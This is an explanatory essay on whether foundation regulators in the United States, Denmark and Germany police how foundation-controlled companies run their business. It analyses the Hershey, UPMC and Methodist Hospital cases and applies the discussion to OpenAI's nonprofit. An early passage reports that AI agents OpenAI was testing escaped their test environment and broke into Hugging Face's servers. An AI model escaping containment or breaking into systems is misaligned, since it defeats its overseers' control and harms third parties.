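# Do foundation regulators police how controlled companies run their business? The record in the United States, Denmark and Germany, and what it means for AI

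## Who supervises a foundation that owns a company

A foundation regulator is a public authority that supervises charitable foundations. It ordinarily checks that a foundation looks after its property, uses it for the purpose the founder chose and does not enrich its own directors. Some foundations also control large businesses. A foundation with most of the votes in a drug maker or a chocolate company chooses that company's directors, who decide what the company makes, where it makes it and how much it spends on safety. The question is whether foundation regulators in the United States, Denmark and Germany have ever judged how such a company does business, or have supervised only the foundation's property and the honesty of its directors.

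A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the developer of ChatGPT. The company is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit, and in October 2025 both let OpenAI restructure in return for commitments, several of them about safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

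Unless the two states can make the nonprofit enforce product safety or hold back a model, the nonprofit's directors alone decide whether and how to use its control of the business.

### Foundations as owners

A foundation-owned company is a business in which a foundation or charitable trust holds enough votes to choose the board. European writers usually call the owner an enterprise foundation or an industrial foundation. Someone, often the company's founder, gives shares to the foundation and can never take them back. According to *What is Enterprise Foundations?*, an introduction from the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School, the foundation then has no owners or members, and no outsider has a claim on its profits or its control. The state watches a foundation's directors mainly because, unlike the directors of an ordinary company, they have no shareholders to answer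 to.

Four companies come up repeatedly in what follows:

- Hershey, the American chocolate maker, in which a charitable trust for the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania holds the controlling interest.
- Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes drugs, which the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls through a holding company, Novo Holdings.
- Bosch, the German engineering group, whose dividends go to a foundation that does not hold the votes.
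- OpenAI, whose nonprofit appoints every director of the business.

In these structures, an owner's share of the votes often differs from its share of the capital. Novo Holdings reports in *The Novo Group* that it holds more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's ordinary share capital but more than 70% of the votes. The gap arises because each A share has ten votes, each B share has one, and Novo Holdings owns all the A shares. Under these voting rules, A shares making up a fifth of a company's capital would carry 71% of the votes, or 200 for every 80 held by other shareholders.

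OpenAI achieves a similar result in a different way. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the Foundation held a 26% stake when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation's control comes from Class N stock, a special class that only it holds. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board. At Bosch, by contrast, the foundation has the economic stake but not the votes, so Bosch strictly falls outside the definition.

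Every foundation also has a charitable purpose, fixed in its founding document. Its directors must pursue that purpose, and the regulator may enforce it. The purpose need not serve the public at large. *Whose Public?*, Brody's 2004 law review article on how American states police charities, says that a nonprofit's creators, funders and board, not the state, choose the class of beneficiaries it serves. A legislature cannot end a charitable trust because it dislikes the trust, although a court may alter the purpose when necessary.

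Foundations' purposes vary widely in how closely they relate to the business. The Hershey trust exists for a school, a purpose that doesn't determine how the company should make chocolate. Danish law separates a foundation's donation goal (its charity) from its activity goal (the company), so owning and looking after a business can itself be part of the purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the business has the same mission, so the purpose concerns the product itself. A regulator asking whether the OpenAI Foundation has served its purpose would fairly quickly end up examining the models, whereas for the Hershey trust it would look at the school.

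### The chain of control

Authority over a foundation-owned company runs from the regulator to the foundation's board, then to the company's board, and then to the company's managers.

| | Hershey | Novo Nordisk | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Attorney general of Pennsylvania | Danish Business Authority | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Foundation | Milton Hershey School Trust | Novo Nordisk Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
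| Means of control | Controlling interest in the shares | Over 70% of votes, through Novo Holdings | Class N stock, with the right to appoint directors |
| Company | Hershey | Novo Nordisk A/S | OpenAI Group PBC |

A regulator can demand accounts and information from the foundation and, in extreme cases, have its board replaced. The foundation's board, in turn, influences the company as a shareholder. Denmark's code of good practice for these foundations, *Anbefalinger god fondsledelse* (2025), describes the foundation's role as appointing company directors, voting at general meetings and providing a stable base for long-term development. It also says the foundation's board should keep up with how its companies are doing, but it does not list giving orders to their managers as part of the role. Novo Holdings nominates two members to Novo Nordisk's board and describes the relationship as arm's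 length, with Novo Nordisk's own board responsible for management and operations. If a company has outside shareholders, its directors owe duties to them too, so they cannot simply carry out the foundation's wishes.

In law, the regulator normally deals with the foundation rather than the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark* describes the Danish Business Authority as supervising the Foundation to ensure that it is managed responsibly and complies with the law and its own articles. The drug company does not appear in that description. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which recorded California's terms for the restructuring, is a contract between the attorney general and the nonprofit, though many clauses describe what the business will do.

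A regulator that objects to a company's product therefore has to show that the foundation's directors broke a duty of their own, not just that the company made a bad decision. For example, the directors might have ignored the charitable purpose when they could have used their votes to serve it.

The chain of supervision is unusually short at OpenAI because the boards of the Foundation and the business have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website from October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business. The critics see a conflict of interest, since those nine must serve both a charitable mission and a company with investors. The overlap could also help a regulator, because a duty enforced against the nonprofit's directors would bind people who also sit on the company's board. At Novo Nordisk, a regulator would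 have to reach the company's board through a holding company and two nominees.

### Three kinds of regulator

In the United States the regulator is the state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, whom voters elect in 43 states by Brody's count. The power comes from English law, which treated the king as *parens patriae*, father of the country, who watched over charities through his attorney general. American states inherited the doctrine, and nearly every attorney general now uses it to oversee charitable trusts and the people who run them. California's attorney general also relies on a statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department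 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

An attorney general can investigate, inspect books and subpoena witnesses, but is only one party in a court dispute, and the judge decides. Brody found that few attorneys general did much work on charities, that their offices lacked money and staff, and that most cases ended in settlements, which were traditionally confidential. The American record therefore shows less than what attorneys general actually did, and the lack of a court ruling does not prove that none ever pressed a charity about its business.

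Denmark has a single national regulator for foundations that run or own businesses, the Danish Business Authority, whose power comes entirely from statute. Before 1985 the country had no general law on foundations and no public supervision of whether they acted legally, according to an article by Feldthusen published by the Carlsberg Foundation. A founder could choose to ask for royal confirmation of the charter and accept supervision in exchange. The present Act on Commercial Foundations, in the 2025 text from Retsinformation, Denmark's official legal database, covers a foundation that is the parent of a company, unless the business is limited in scope or is an insignificant part of the foundation's wealth. According to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024), a new foundation must notify the authority within two weeks and have assets of at least 300,000 kroner (about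 €40,000), and the authority then reviews whether its charter is lawful and states a specific purpose.

Germany has no national foundation regulator. Each state has its own foundation authority, which acts under that state's foundation law. These authorities exercise legality supervision, which means they review whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter, but not whether its decisions are wise. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundations Model Law*, a proposed template for national legislation, also has an article titled "Legality supervision". The Center for Corporate Governance describes supervision of enterprise foundations generally in the same terms, adding that regulators "cannot challenge bad business decisions". This leaves open what happens when a business decision is bad because it defeats the purpose in the charter, since compliance with the charter is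 a legal matter.

### Four levels of intervention

Regulators intervene in very different things, and much of the disagreement about their record comes from lumping these together. Suppose a foundation holds 60% of the votes in a company that makes children's car seats, and its charter commits it to paying for children's hospitals. The regulator might act at any of four levels:

- Asset preservation, which means keeping the foundation's property intact and in use for its purpose. The board has put nearly all its spare cash into one speculative hotel project, and the regulator makes it spread the risk.
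- Self-dealing, which is the use of the foundation's property or position by its directors for their own gain. The chair has the foundation buy her brother's farm at twice its value, and the regulator recovers the money.
- Structural decisions, which are choices about ownership or control, such as selling the company, amending the charter or changing the board. The foundation agrees to sell its shares to a competitor, and the regulator asks a court to stop the sale.
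- Operating decisions, which are choices about how the company does business, such as product safety, plant closures, sourcing or the release of a product. The buckle on one model of seat sometimes fails, the company goes on selling it, and the regulator orders the foundation to get it withdrawn.

Regulators everywhere focus on whether a foundation preserves its assets and avoids self-dealing, which are matters of the foundation's own conduct. Structural decisions change the company's future, but the foundation usually makes them because it holds the votes. Only operating decisions belong to the company's board and managers, and only for these does the regulator have to act through the foundation's board to correct the company's board.

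A case's level depends on which decision the regulator is reviewing. Blocking a sale is therefore structural even when the regulator's motive is to protect jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the Hershey trust from selling its controlling interest in 2002, and his campaign for governor later credited him with saving 6,000 jobs. But the decision he was reviewing was the trust's plan to sell. The injunction did not cover staffing, so Hershey's managers could still have closed a factory the next month, and a new owner might have closed none. Conversely, if a regulator removed the car-seat foundation's directors because they had tolerated the faulty buckle, the remedy would be structural, but the decision under review would be an operating one.

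Some cases will still be hard to classify. A product scandal can destroy the value of a foundation's shares, so a regulator could describe a safety intervention as asset preservation. Brody sees a related problem in the United States, where officials can persuade themselves that a board acting against the wishes of "the community" has been disloyal to the charity, and then treat a dispute over business judgment as a breach of duty. A single agreement can also span several levels. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in one sentence that he had secured both the proper use of charitable assets and a priority for safety.

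The source of the power matters as much as the level. Besides supervising charities, American attorneys general enforce laws that bind every business, whoever owns it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the November 2026 suit, names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and concerns operating decisions about how OpenAI tested and monitored its models. But its caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. California could bring such a suit against a developer with ordinary shareholders, so the case is weak evidence of what a regulator can do through its authority over foundations.

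Brody argues that a regulator should remedy self-dealing and leave a charity board's business judgment alone. The other view is that a regulator should enforce the charitable purpose wherever the foundation's control extends, including inside the company. *Update* (2026), from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, applies this second view to the Hugging Face attack, insisting that the nonprofit "ultimately must answer" for how it handled the incident.

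## The case for stopping at assets and self-dealing

Brody would leave business judgment to a charity's board, but she doesn't claim that boards usually judge well, and she complains that many nonprofit managers lack energy. Her argument is about who has the right to decide, and what tends to happen when an elected official takes over decisions that a founder gave to someone else.

### The board's discretion

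A founder who leaves a company to a foundation also decides who will run the foundation. The deed of trust for Milton Hershey's school gives the trustee and the school's managers "full power and authority" over investments, and frees them from liability for using it in good faith. An attorney general who overrules them on an investment therefore also overrules Hershey's decision to leave investments to them.

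On this view, the regulator's job begins when directors breach a duty. Brody writes that an attorney general should correct breaches the board has not remedied itself, but is not a "super" member of the board. This is partly for practical reasons, since judges and attorneys general have no special knowledge of how to run a hospital or a museum, and the United States has hundreds of thousands of charities.

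Brody would still let regulators pursue more than theft. In 2001 the Art Institute of Chicago had nearly $400 million of its $667 million endowment in hedge funds when one investment of $23 million lost almost all its value. She uses the case to suggest that more enforcement against wayward directors might do some good, even if they lose only their reputations. A regulator could ask whether the museum's finance committee understood what it was buying, but could not order the museum to buy government bonds instead.

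When a foundation owns a company, the regulator faces a further obstacle, because the company is a separate legal person. In the earlier car-seat example, the foundation owns only shares, while the company owns the factory and the designs, signs the contracts and is responsible to customers when a buckle fails.

New York's courts applied this distinction in *Lefkowitz v. Lebensfeld*, which ended in 1980. The state's attorney general had sued several companies to make them pay overdue dividends on preferred shares that charities owned. The courts held that he had no authority to do so because the charities could sue for themselves. The state's highest court said that letting him sue in their place would give him "all but unlimited and uncontrolled power" to act as a charity's alter ego. He could proceed against the charities' directors if they had failed in their duties.

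A suit against the foundation's directors might still examine some of how the company is run. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, requires trustees who control a corporation to choose directors or managers who will run it in the beneficiaries' best interests. A trustee can't answer every complaint about the company by saying that it is a separate legal person, because the trustee still has to justify how it used its votes.

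Supporters of the narrow view worry most that such a power would have no clear limit. In the Hershey case, the attorney general argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. But almost anything a charity does helps some members of the public and hurts others. A hospital that closes a ward harms its patients, and a university that sells a building may harm the shops nearby. If harm to the public is enough to justify intervention, an attorney general can intervene in all of these decisions. One appeal judge in the Hershey case dissented largely for this reason.

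The Hershey trustees defined public benefit more narrowly, as a charity achieving its own specific purpose, which in their case was running a school. That definition would keep an attorney general from intervening in how the chocolate business is run. It would give much less protection to OpenAI's nonprofit, whose purpose concerns the product itself.

### Local favouritism and paternalism

Brody's article is mainly about two failings that she calls parochialism and paternalism. Parochialism is favouring the people who live near a charity over the people it exists to serve. Officials are paternalistic when they excuse directors' failings to avoid discouraging volunteers, and also when they make directors' decisions for them.

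Parochialism has a reasonable basis, since donors often think locally and regulators ought to respect what donors wanted. But an attorney general may go on to assume that everything a charity owns belongs where the charity began. In the early 1970s, Sailors' Snug Harbor, a retirement home for seamen on Staten Island, asked a court to let it move to North Carolina. New York's attorney general objected that the new site was remote and lacked the opportunities of New York City. The court allowed the move. The residents were 77 on average, and in recent years fewer than 15% of them had lived in the city before they entered the home.

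Banner Health, an Arizona nonprofit with hospitals and nursing homes in eight states, had a similar dispute when it sold facilities in North and South Dakota. Both states' attorneys general tried to keep the proceeds in their states. In North Dakota, a trial judge dismissed the state's claim and the state appealed. Banner then paid $1 million to settle, although the settlement described the claims as resting on "novel and untested legal theories".

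According to Brody, charities usually settle because a long fight with the state can frighten off donors and staff. Outsiders rarely have legal standing to complain that an attorney general has gone too far. Brody fears that, as a result, boards will take fewer risks and volunteers will be less willing to serve on them.

Elections add to the problem. Brody notes that state attorneys general are known for wanting to become governor, as Pennsylvania's did at the time of the Hershey sale. She expects elected officials to avoid politically dangerous cases and take up popular ones, even when the only issue is a business decision. No state official has an offsetting incentive to protect the beneficiaries of a national or international charity.

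These well-publicised disputes are not a representative sample, and Brody herself cites the warning that the plural of anecdote is not data. Most of them also concern where a charity's money or buildings should go. Product safety gives officials different incentives. If an attorney general made a foundation fix a dangerous car seat, most of the children he protected would probably live in other states, while the factory's workers might well be his own voters. Parochialism would then make him do too little. An attorney general supervising OpenAI's nonprofit might likewise care more about keeping jobs in the state than about the safety of people elsewhere. Brody's point about popular cases still applies, though, because an attorney general running for governor would want to take up a frightening AI incident.

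### What the Hershey share price shows

In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) tried to estimate the financial cost of the attorney general's intervention at Hershey. They studied agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who manage property don't gain or lose by the results. A charity's trustees don't get richer when its investments do well, and it has no owner to dismiss them when the investments do badly.

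In 2002 the trust held about 32% of Hershey's shares and 77% of the votes, and those shares made up 57% of its assets. The trustees wanted to sell their controlling interest to spread the risk. Dividing money among several companies can reduce risk without lowering the expected return. If ten companies have the same expected return, and their returns are independent and each have variance *s*², then money split equally among them has a variance of 10 × (1/10)² × *s*², or a tenth of *s*². A regulator concerned only with preserving the trust's assets therefore had good reason to welcome a sale.

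Klick and Sitkoff reasoned that competent trustees with so many votes would already have made Hershey's managers run the company as profitably as possible. News of a sale should then have left the share price unchanged or even lowered it. If the price rose, investors must have thought that the company would be worth more under another owner.

To measure the effect they used an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of some news with its normal behaviour. They took the 100 trading days before the announcement and estimated how Hershey's shares usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

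expected return = λ + φ × return on the S&P 500

Here λ is a constant and φ is the usual response of Hershey's shares to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. On July 25, 2002, when the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the news, the shares rose 25.3%. The expected return, given the market that day, was −0.2%, so the abnormal return was 25.5%.

| Date in 2002 | News | Previous close | Close | Abnormal return |
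|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Plan to sell becomes public | $62.50 | $78.30 | +25.5% |
| September 4 | Court blocks the sale for the time being | $75.60 | $72.51 | −4.7% |
| September 18 | First trading day after the trustees give up | $73.81 | $65.00 | −11.8% |

The July rise was about 21 times the normal daily variation in Hershey's abnormal returns, far too large to be chance. Klick and Sitkoff also compared these dates with 600 randomly chosen days from the years around the sale. The announcement and the cancellation still stood out clearly, but the fall on the day of the court order did not. By that test, chance alone would produce a fall that large about 9% of the time.

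Cadbury Schweppes, Tootsie Roll and ConAgra also rose unusually on July 25. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that unrelated news had probably lifted part of the industry, because these companies' shares did not fall noticeably when the sale collapsed. A fall would have been likely if their shares had risen because investors expected a new owner of Hershey to make less chocolate, which would have helped competitors. Allowing for the unrelated news reduces Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%.

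They then converted the percentage into dollars. Hershey's market value at the July 25 close was $10.7 billion, and 25.5% of that is $2.7 billion, their estimate of what blocking the sale cost shareholders. The trust's 32% share of that loss was a little over $860 million, which they rounded down to $850 million, or about 15% of the trust's value that year. Other shareholders, who had no connection with the charity, lost more than twice as much as the trust.

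Both figures are too high because Klick and Sitkoff applied the percentage return to the share price after the rise instead of the price before it. At the earlier price of $62.50 a share, the company was worth about $8.5 billion, which brings the loss down to $2.2 billion. Multiplying the $15.80 rise by the roughly 137 million shares gives the same answer.

| Method | Loss to all shareholders | Trust's 32% |
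|---|---|---|
| Klick and Sitkoff: 25.5% of the value after the rise | $2.7 billion | $0.85 billion |
| 25.5% of the value before the rise | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 22.6% of the value before the rise | $1.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Fall of $8.81 a share on September 18 | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |

Klick and Sitkoff did not rely on the September fall, because by then the price already reflected doubts about whether the sale would happen. The highest bid, $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, implies a loss of $5.1 billion by their method, but they distrusted that figure too, since Wrigley's managers might have been willing to overpay. Even the lowest of these estimates is a large sum for a charity to forgo.

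#### Objections and replies

One objection Klick and Sitkoff answer is that the trustees may have watched the company closely but made it too cautious, because the school depended on its dividends. Suppose Hershey could choose between a certain $100 and a 60% chance of $200, which is worth $120 on average. An investor with many holdings would take the gamble, but a trust with most of its money in Hershey might not. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trust could have sold its shares at the higher price and bought a safer mix of investments, so its caution still cost the school money.

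The price may instead have risen because investors expected a buyer to overpay, perhaps to build a business empire. In that case, the rise would not be evidence of how well the trustees had overseen Hershey. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trustees should then have taken the buyer's money for the school. This is a good answer as far as the trust is concerned. But the buyer's own shareholders would pay for the excess, which would weaken Klick and Sitkoff's further claim that blocking the sale made society as a whole worse off.

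Similarly, the share price doesn't count losses to workers and neighbours. If a buyer closed a factory and saved the wages, the price would reflect the gain to Hershey's shareholders, even though part of that gain came at the expense of the workers and the town. Klick and Sitkoff point out that $850 million comes to about $67,000 for each resident of Hershey or $62,000 for each employee, and they doubt that the town's benefit was worth that much, but they did not measure it. The sum is also about $140,000 for each of the 6,000 jobs that the attorney general's campaign said he had saved. Whether that was too much depends on how much losing a job harms a worker and a small town. The jobs weren't safe even with the trust still in control. In 2007, Hershey announced layoffs, plant closings in the United States and a new factory in Mexico.

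A share price can't show what Milton Hershey wanted either. The deed is better evidence, and nothing in it required the trustees to keep the company. It is less clear that the lost money would have reached any children. The school already had more income than it spent, and it had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. Klick and Sitkoff accept that another $850 million would not have affected how the school ran day to day. Brody adds that in 1999 a court refused to let the trust spend $25 million a year on an institute for training teachers. The trust could have used the proceeds of a sale to take in many more children, but it had shown little sign of using the money it already had that way.

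The study also gives less support to boards than the narrow view requires. Klick and Sitkoff blame the trustees as well as the attorney general, because the trustees had three-quarters of the votes and failed to make the company more valuable. They look for better supervisors and mention a larger role for the federal tax authority, a new federal agency and a right for donors to sue. They also say that the size of agency costs at other charities can't be inferred from one unusual trust.

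Finally, the disputed decision was a sale, which is structural. An official who misjudged a sale, with a market price to guide him, might do worse at judging a product's safety, but an event study could not test this. If a regulator made an AI developer delay a model, the developer's value would probably fall, and the method would count the fall as a loss whether or not the model was dangerous.

### Separating the foundation from the company

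The United States Congress dealt with foundation-owned companies without requiring anyone to supervise the business. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 limited how much of a company a private foundation (roughly, a charity funded by one donor or family) could own. As Brody describes the rule, the limit was 20% of any one business, or 35% if nobody related to the donor or the foundation held stock in the business. Tax lawyers call holdings above the limit "excess business holdings". Large foundations that held majority stakes had to sell them.

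Congress feared that donors would use foundations to keep control of their companies, and that the foundations would then put the company's needs ahead of their charitable work. The rule removes that conflict by limiting how much of a company a foundation can own. Officials can enforce it by checking how many shares a foundation has, without deciding whether the company is well run. The disadvantage is that the rule applies equally to a foundation that has been an excellent owner.

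The Hershey trust escaped the rule. Congress exempted schools, but the trust is legally an endowment that supports a school, so the same Act created a category of "supporting organizations" outside the rule. Brody reports that Congress did this with the Hershey trust in mind. The trust therefore faced no federal pressure to sell, and more than thirty years later Pennsylvania's attorney general could argue that it should not sell.

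New York's attorney general used separation as a remedy in a case involving *Reader's Digest*, protecting charities' money without having to intervene in how the magazine was run. The magazine's founders, DeWitt and Lila Wallace, had set up seven supporting organizations, which held nonvoting stock in the company for the benefit of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, Lincoln Center and other institutions. In the 1990s the stock fell sharply and the company slashed its dividends, while its executives dominated the boards of the organizations that held the stock. In 2001 the attorney general persuaded the organizations to dissolve and pass their holdings, worth $1.7 billion, to the charities, which were then free to sell.

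Separating a foundation from its company works well when the foundation owns the company only to raise money for something else. Government bonds can fund a museum as well as shares in a publisher can. But after a separation the company goes on making the same product, under owners who may have no charitable purpose for a regulator to enforce. If a founder created the foundation to control how the company behaves, selling the shares would leave the foundation with plenty of money but no way to exercise that control.

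## The case for following the charitable purpose into the business

Some founders leave a company to a foundation because they care how the company behaves. Suppose the car-seat foundation's charter committed it to making car travel safer for children, not to paying for hospitals. Its directors invest prudently and take nothing for themselves. They know that the buckle on one of the company's seats sometimes fails, but they never use their 60% of the votes to get it fixed. A regulator who looked only at assets and self-dealing would find nothing to correct, although the directors had failed at the one task the founder gave them.

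### From the purpose to the product

The argument for intervening in such a case has four steps:

1. Directors must pursue the purpose in the charter, which American lawyers call the duty of obedience. Under Pennsylvania's nonprofit law, for example, a charity's board holds its property in trust for the purposes in its articles of incorporation.
2. Control of a company is part of that property. Shares bring votes as well as dividends, and the founder gave both for the same purpose.
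3. If the purpose covers how the business should behave, directors who knowingly let it behave otherwise are misusing their control.
4. The regulator may enforce the purpose, so it may make the directors use their control properly or ask a court to replace them.

The second step extends the argument to foundation-owned companies. *Charitable Trusts and Organizations and the Role of Pennsylvania's Attorney General* (2018), an outline of that state's law, describes the attorney general's authority as covering "all property committed to charitable purposes". If a donor gave a building for use as a clinic and the directors left it empty, they would be wasting it. On the purpose-based view, directors can waste a foundation's votes in a company in the same way. The argument is especially strong for the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock, which carries control of the board separately from the Foundation's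 economic stake. That stock seems to have no charitable use except to influence the business.

Someone who holds this view can accept much of what Brody says about discretion. The charter fixes the foundation's purpose, but the founder usually lets the directors choose how to pursue it. The car-seat foundation's board could press for a new buckle or for dropping the model, and a regulator should accept either choice. But the board could not decide to keep the seats on sale because a recall would cost too much.

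The purpose also limits the regulator. An attorney general who relies on the public interest in general, as Pennsylvania's did over Hershey, can object to almost anything a charity does. If he relies on the purpose, he has to point to words in the charter and show that the business is defeating the purpose they state. This restrains him more when the purpose is something a laboratory can test, such as whether a car seat protects a child in a crash, than when the charter only says "charitable" or "beneficial", which no test will settle.

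American health-care charities are a good test of the theory, because treating patients is both their business and their charitable activity. If courts won't enforce the charitable purpose there, they are unlikely to enforce it through a foundation's shares in a separate company.

### UPMC and Highmark's patients

UPMC, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, controls a large group of hospitals and doctors' practices and also sells health insurance. Highmark, another nonprofit insurer, had long paid UPMC agreed prices to treat its members. In 2011 Highmark announced that it would take over UPMC's main hospital competitor in the region, and UPMC refused to renew the contracts. Once they expired, Highmark's members would be "out of network" at UPMC and face much higher charges.

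State officials arranged extra time, and in 2014 UPMC and Highmark each signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The decrees protected many of Highmark's members until June 30, 2019. In February 2019 Josh Shapiro, then Pennsylvania's attorney general, asked the court to change the decrees and extend them indefinitely.

The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Commonwealth's Petition to Modify Consent Decrees* (2019) is a near-textbook statement of the purpose theory. UPMC's articles of incorporation committed it to "developing a high quality, cost effective and accessible health care system". The state argued that UPMC was defeating this purpose by shutting out patients with a competitor's insurance. It alleged that in 2013 UPMC had turned away members of one Highmark plan even when they offered to pay cash, and had told a patient who had spent four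 years on the transplant waiting list to find another hospital. The state said another patient had to pay $65,181.70 before UPMC would remove a brain cyst that could have caused sudden death.

Shapiro relied on several kinds of law at once:

- A clause in the decrees allowed the court to modify them in the public interest.
- The state's charitable-fundraising law forbids charities to mislead donors. UPMC had told donors that everyone who came through its doors would have access to the best care, and had reported $1.27 billion in contributions and grants over twelve years.
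- Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive advertising by any business, charitable or not.
- Nonprofit and trust law requires a charity's directors to serve its purpose. The state said UPMC was "defeating the very purposes of the corporate charter".

Only the claim under nonprofit and trust law depended wholly on the purpose theory. But Shapiro asked the court to intervene extensively in UPMC's business. UPMC's hospitals would have to negotiate with any insurer that wanted a contract and, if talks failed after 90 days, accept an arbitrator's choice between the two sides' final offers. UPMC would also have to stop adding charges for the use of its buildings and replace most of the board members who had served since 2013.

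UPMC (2019) replied that an attorney general's powers over charities "concern only major transactions involving nonprofits and the preservation of charitable assets", and did not let him redesign a charity's business model. It said Pennsylvania's legislature had repeatedly rejected forced contracts between hospitals and insurers, and had left the subject to the health and insurance departments. In a later filing, UPMC (2019) added that the state had acknowledged that it had no power to compel a contract covering the whole hospital group.

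UPMC also argued that, even if the purpose theory were correct, its mission did not promise everybody care at the lower prices that insurers negotiate. "Accessible" could mean that a hospital is nearby, that it treats emergencies, that ordinary people can afford it or that it takes every insurance plan. The articles did not specify which meaning applied, so the court would have had to choose.

In April 2019 Judge Robert Simpson refused to extend the UPMC-Highmark consent decrees beyond their agreed end date. He let the state's other 17 requested changes go forward, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Brief for Appellant* (2019). This was a limited victory for the state, because he was only deciding whether to dismiss the requests at the start. Commins (2019) reported in *Pennsylvania Court Rejects AG's Efforts to Extend UPMC-Highmark Consent Decree* that Simpson did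 not rule on the attorney general's authority over nonprofits or on whether UPMC was meeting its charitable obligations.

In May the state's supreme court found the state's reading of the modification clause plausible and sent the case back to Simpson, according to Justia's *Pennsylvania v. UPMC, et al* (2019). On June 14 he ruled against the state a second time. Ten days later UPMC and Highmark agreed to a ten-year contract that kept UPMC's hospitals open to Highmark's members. Shapiro said he would withdraw the suit, and his office would keep monitoring UPMC under charity law, according to WITF's *Health care giants UPMC, Highmark reach 11th-hour agreement* (2019).

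The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *10-Year Agreement Between Healthcare Giants Impacts Approximately 1.9 Million Western PA Residents* (2020) credits Shapiro's work with UPMC and Highmark for the agreement. He probably helped, since he had been negotiating with both before the June ruling, and the claims about UPMC's charitable duties were still undecided. But the governor was also involved, and both organisations had commercial reasons to settle. The agreement was also narrower than Shapiro's petition, which had asked for a duty to deal with all insurers, because it was a contract with only one.

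The politics fit Brody's account, since this was a popular cause for an elected official, and Shapiro later became governor. But it was not obviously local favouritism, because UPMC's hospitals existed to treat the people of western Pennsylvania.

### Charity care at Methodist Hospital

Texas had tried the purpose theory against a hospital almost thirty years earlier, and in that case a judge did rule on it. In 1990 the state's attorney general sued Methodist Hospital in Houston for providing too little charity care, meaning free or discounted care for patients who can't pay (Texas Hospital Association, *Charity Care and Community Benefit in Texas*, 2026).

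The fullest account of the arguments is Rey-Bear's *Judicial Enforcement of Charitable Care Requirements for Nonprofit Hospitals' Tax-Exempt Status* (1993), which he wrote as a law student. Methodist was chartered for "benevolent, charitable, and educational purposes". The state argued that its directors therefore had a duty to treat people who could not pay, and that a property tax exemption worth about $35 million a year strengthened this duty. The state offered statements from patients whom Methodist had turned away. The hospital replied that neither its charter nor any Texas statute or court decision required a particular amount of free care, and that its medical research and teaching of doctors were charitable too.

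Courts elsewhere had disagreed about what makes a hospital a charity. A federal appeals court had let the tax authorities treat a hospital as charitable for promoting the health of its community, even if poor patients got free care only in the emergency room. In 1985 the Utah Supreme Court decided that a hospital had to give the public more than a for-profit hospital would to count as a charity. A Texas judge could have used either answer to interpret Methodist's charter.

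Judge Peter Lowry dismissed the Texas case in February 1993 without a trial. He said the attorney general had no power to tell charities "how to allocate their resources", and that the need for more care for the poor was a question for legislators. He also ruled that the suit was an improper way to attack a tax exemption that local officials had granted.

Another of Lowry's reasons bore directly on the purpose theory. He found that the directors had not breached their duty, accepting Methodist's argument that a breach required an *ultra vires* act, meaning one beyond the corporation's legal powers. On that reasoning, directors breach their duty if they do something the charter doesn't allow, but not if they do too little of what the charity is for, so the car-seat directors who ignored the buckle would not have breached theirs.

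Rey-Bear thought the ruling left the state unable to enforce charitable trusts, and that the state had a fair chance on appeal. His criticism has some force, because whether a hospital has abandoned its charitable work depends partly on how many poor patients it treats, and Lowry decided the point without hearing the evidence. But the attorney general would still have had to explain how much free care was enough. No higher court considered the matter, because the Texas Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal in June at the request of both sides (*State of Texas v. the Methodist Hospital*, 1993).

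They had settled because the legislature had supplied the missing figure. Senate Bill 427, which took effect on September 1, 1993, required nonprofit hospitals to plan for charity care, report it and provide a minimum amount. Kitchen and Fant (1993) explain how the minimum came about in *Tax Exemption and Public Accountability*. Kitchen was an assistant attorney general, and the attorney general's office supported the bill. The original draft required only a "reasonable" amount, given the community's needs and the hospital's resources. Legislators added formulas at the request of hospitals that wanted more certainty. A hospital could, for example, match the value of its tax benefits or spend 4% of its net patient revenue on charity care. For a hospital with $200 million in net patient revenue, the 4% formula requires $8 million a year.

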